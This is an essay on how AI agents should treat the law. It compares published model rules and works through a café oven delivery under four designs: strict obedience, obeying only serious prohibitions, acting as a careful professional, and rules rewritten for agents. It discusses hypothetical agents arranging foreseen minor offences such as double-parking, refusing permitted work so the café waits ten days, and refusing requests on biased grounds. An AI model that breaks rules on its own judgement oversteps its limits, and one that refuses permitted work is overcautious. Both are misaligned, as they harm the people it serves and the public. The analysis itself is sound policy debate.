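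Anthropic addressed this danger in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Because people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier or an official might. It treats conscience and professional culture as a backstop when the letter of the law would permit a catastrophe. For ordinary work, it tells Claude to consider what a highly ethical and effective professional would do, which includes following relevant laws. Kolt and colleagues note that an earlier version of the constitution borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

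The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec state more directly that the assistant must comply with applicable laws, but OpenAI added that it was still working out how to handle conflicts, especially for agents. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, which THE Journal reported in September 2026, would have a model fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Read literally, the OpenAI and Microsoft provisions are close to a duty to obey everything, while Anthropic's leaves more to judgement.

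### An oven and nowhere to unload

These choices matter in everyday work. Suppose a café owner asks an AI agent to get a 150-kilogram oven delivered tomorrow. The street has no lawful place to unload, and the nearest loading bay is 400 metres away. Van drivers usually double-park outside the café for about six minutes, which blocks one lane, and parking officers mostly let them. Wheeling the oven from the loading bay would take two people an extra forty minutes and cost £40. The council would reserve a space outside the café for £60, but it needs ten days' notice.

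The agent will not be driving, so it could hire a carrier, ask nothing about parking and leave the driver to commit the offence. Any design that counted only the agent's own acts would allow this, so we assume that the agent must also take account of breaches it can plainly foresee.

An agent that must obey every law pays for the trolley. Nobody blocks the lane, and if the agent explains the extra £40, the owner may ask the council for a loading bay. But if the pavement is too narrow for the trolley, the café goes without an oven for ten days to prevent a six-minute obstruction. The council has in effect made that decision through a parking rule it may have written without considering deliveries like this one. The owner may then switch to a less law-abiding agent.

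**Obey only serious prohibitions.** Parking rules are not on the list, so the agent books a van that it expects to double-park, which saves the owner £40. If ten vans a day do this, they block the lane for an hour in total, which is probably tolerable. If cheap agents lead people to order 80 deliveries a day, the lane is blocked for eight hours. Basic tort law would still stop the agent from knowingly endangering anyone, such as by blocking an ambulance, but no single delivery causes the congestion. Whoever writes the list decides whether it includes parking rules. Unless a legislature writes it, an AI company with no knowledge of the street will make that decision.

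**Act as a careful professional would.** The agent asks whether the café can take the oven at 6 a.m., when the street is quiet. It uses the trolley if practical and accepts double-parking only as a last resort, outside rush hour and with the driver at the wheel. It also warns the owner about a possible fine. This approach is closest to how a good human dispatcher behaves, because the agent treats an oven differently from a bunch of flowers that somebody could easily carry from the bay.

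Such judgement is hard to check, however. A company that wrote down the conditions for double-parking would have a published policy of breaking the law. Regulators did not accept such a policy from Tesla when its cars rolled through stop signs. The agent might also be more lenient with some customers than with others. The workshop proceedings raise the possibility of an agent learning to refuse requests from men that it would accept from women, because men commit more violent crime. And once agents arranged most deliveries, they would set the custom they were supposed to learn from careful people. The developer makes the decision, and a court reviews it only if something goes wrong.

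**Agents could follow rules rewritten for AI.** The council could let vans stop in the lane for up to six minutes outside the rush hour if an agent books one of twenty daily slots and pays £3. The lane would then be blocked for no more than two hours a day, and even an agent that follows rules literally could arrange the delivery. Elected councillors would decide in advance how much stopping to allow, and could change the number of slots if the traffic got worse. But they would have to write the rule, consult residents and do the same for other streets, and people without an agent would need some other way to book.

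Parts of this already exist for human drivers. New York City lets commercial vehicles double-park briefly to make deliveries if there is no free space within 100 feet, except in midtown Manhattan during most of the day. It also lets delivery companies pay reduced, preset fines if they give up the right to contest their tickets. The rule for the café's street would work best if it covered everyone and the software just made it easier to follow.

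Rewriting the rule is the best answer for the café, but that won't happen by tomorrow. Until it does, the careful professional seems the least bad choice for private errands like this one, where the harm is small and easy to see. Stricter obedience is worth more inconvenience when an agent runs a prison or chooses whom to audit, because officials there may have strong motives to stretch any discretion they are given, and the injured person may have nobody to sue.

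### What refusing illegal acts leaves untouched

The oven involves a broad rule and a fine that works like a price. The designs do not deal equally well with the other ways in which law depends on human limits:

| What the law depends on | Obey every law | Obey only serious prohibitions | Careful professional | Rewritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines set for rare detection | Agent never pays, so useful breaches stop | Agent can treat small fines as prices | Agent occasionally risks a fine | Legislators can sell permission |
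| Officials who narrow broad rules | No leeway | Leeway for minor rules | Leeway case by case | A narrower rule |
| Effort that holds back claims | No effect | No effect | Some restraint | Charges or caps |
| Gaps that few people can use | No effect | No effect | Some restraint | Closed once somebody finds them |
| Reform that begins with a breach | Fewer breaches to learn from | Minor breaches continue | A few breaches continue | Legislators must act unprompted |

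The "no effect" entries cover a large part of the problem. An agent that refuses every illegal act can still send forty valid demands in a morning, because each one is lawful. It can also pump its full allowance from a river that has too little water for everyone to do the same. Stricter compliance makes no difference, since neither act breaks the law.

Kolt and colleagues hope that laws written for people could limit the speed and scale of AI agents. Laws can do this where they require a permit, a waiting period or a human signature. But few laws limit how many letters a person may send, because the effort of writing them used to keep the number down. Kolt and colleagues also suggest borrowing from the professional rules that forbid lawyers to make frivolous or abusive claims. Those rules would have covered the man who sent a program to 100,000 websites to create his own grievances, but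 not an agent whose forty complaints about missing records are all justified.

A reader of O'Keefe's 2022 posts gave an example from voting that shows why obedience is the wrong test for some gaps. If a referendum counts only when enough people vote, opponents who expect to lose can defeat it by staying at home, which neither obeys nor disobeys any rule. At present, organising this takes a campaign, and many opponents still vote no. If millions of people asked their AI agents how best to oppose a proposal, the agents could all lawfully advise them to stay at home.

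A careful professional might hold back in some of these cases, as a good lawyer tells a client that a claim is not worth pursuing. But professionals also owe loyalty to their clients, and a client who needs the water or the refund could fairly complain about an agent that left it to others. Restraint by one agent also achieves little if the rest carry on. Only somebody with authority over all of them can lower the river allowance, charge for claims or drop the minimum turnout. Law-following agents would at least make those new limits unusually effective, because they would obey a cap on pumping even where no inspector read the meter.
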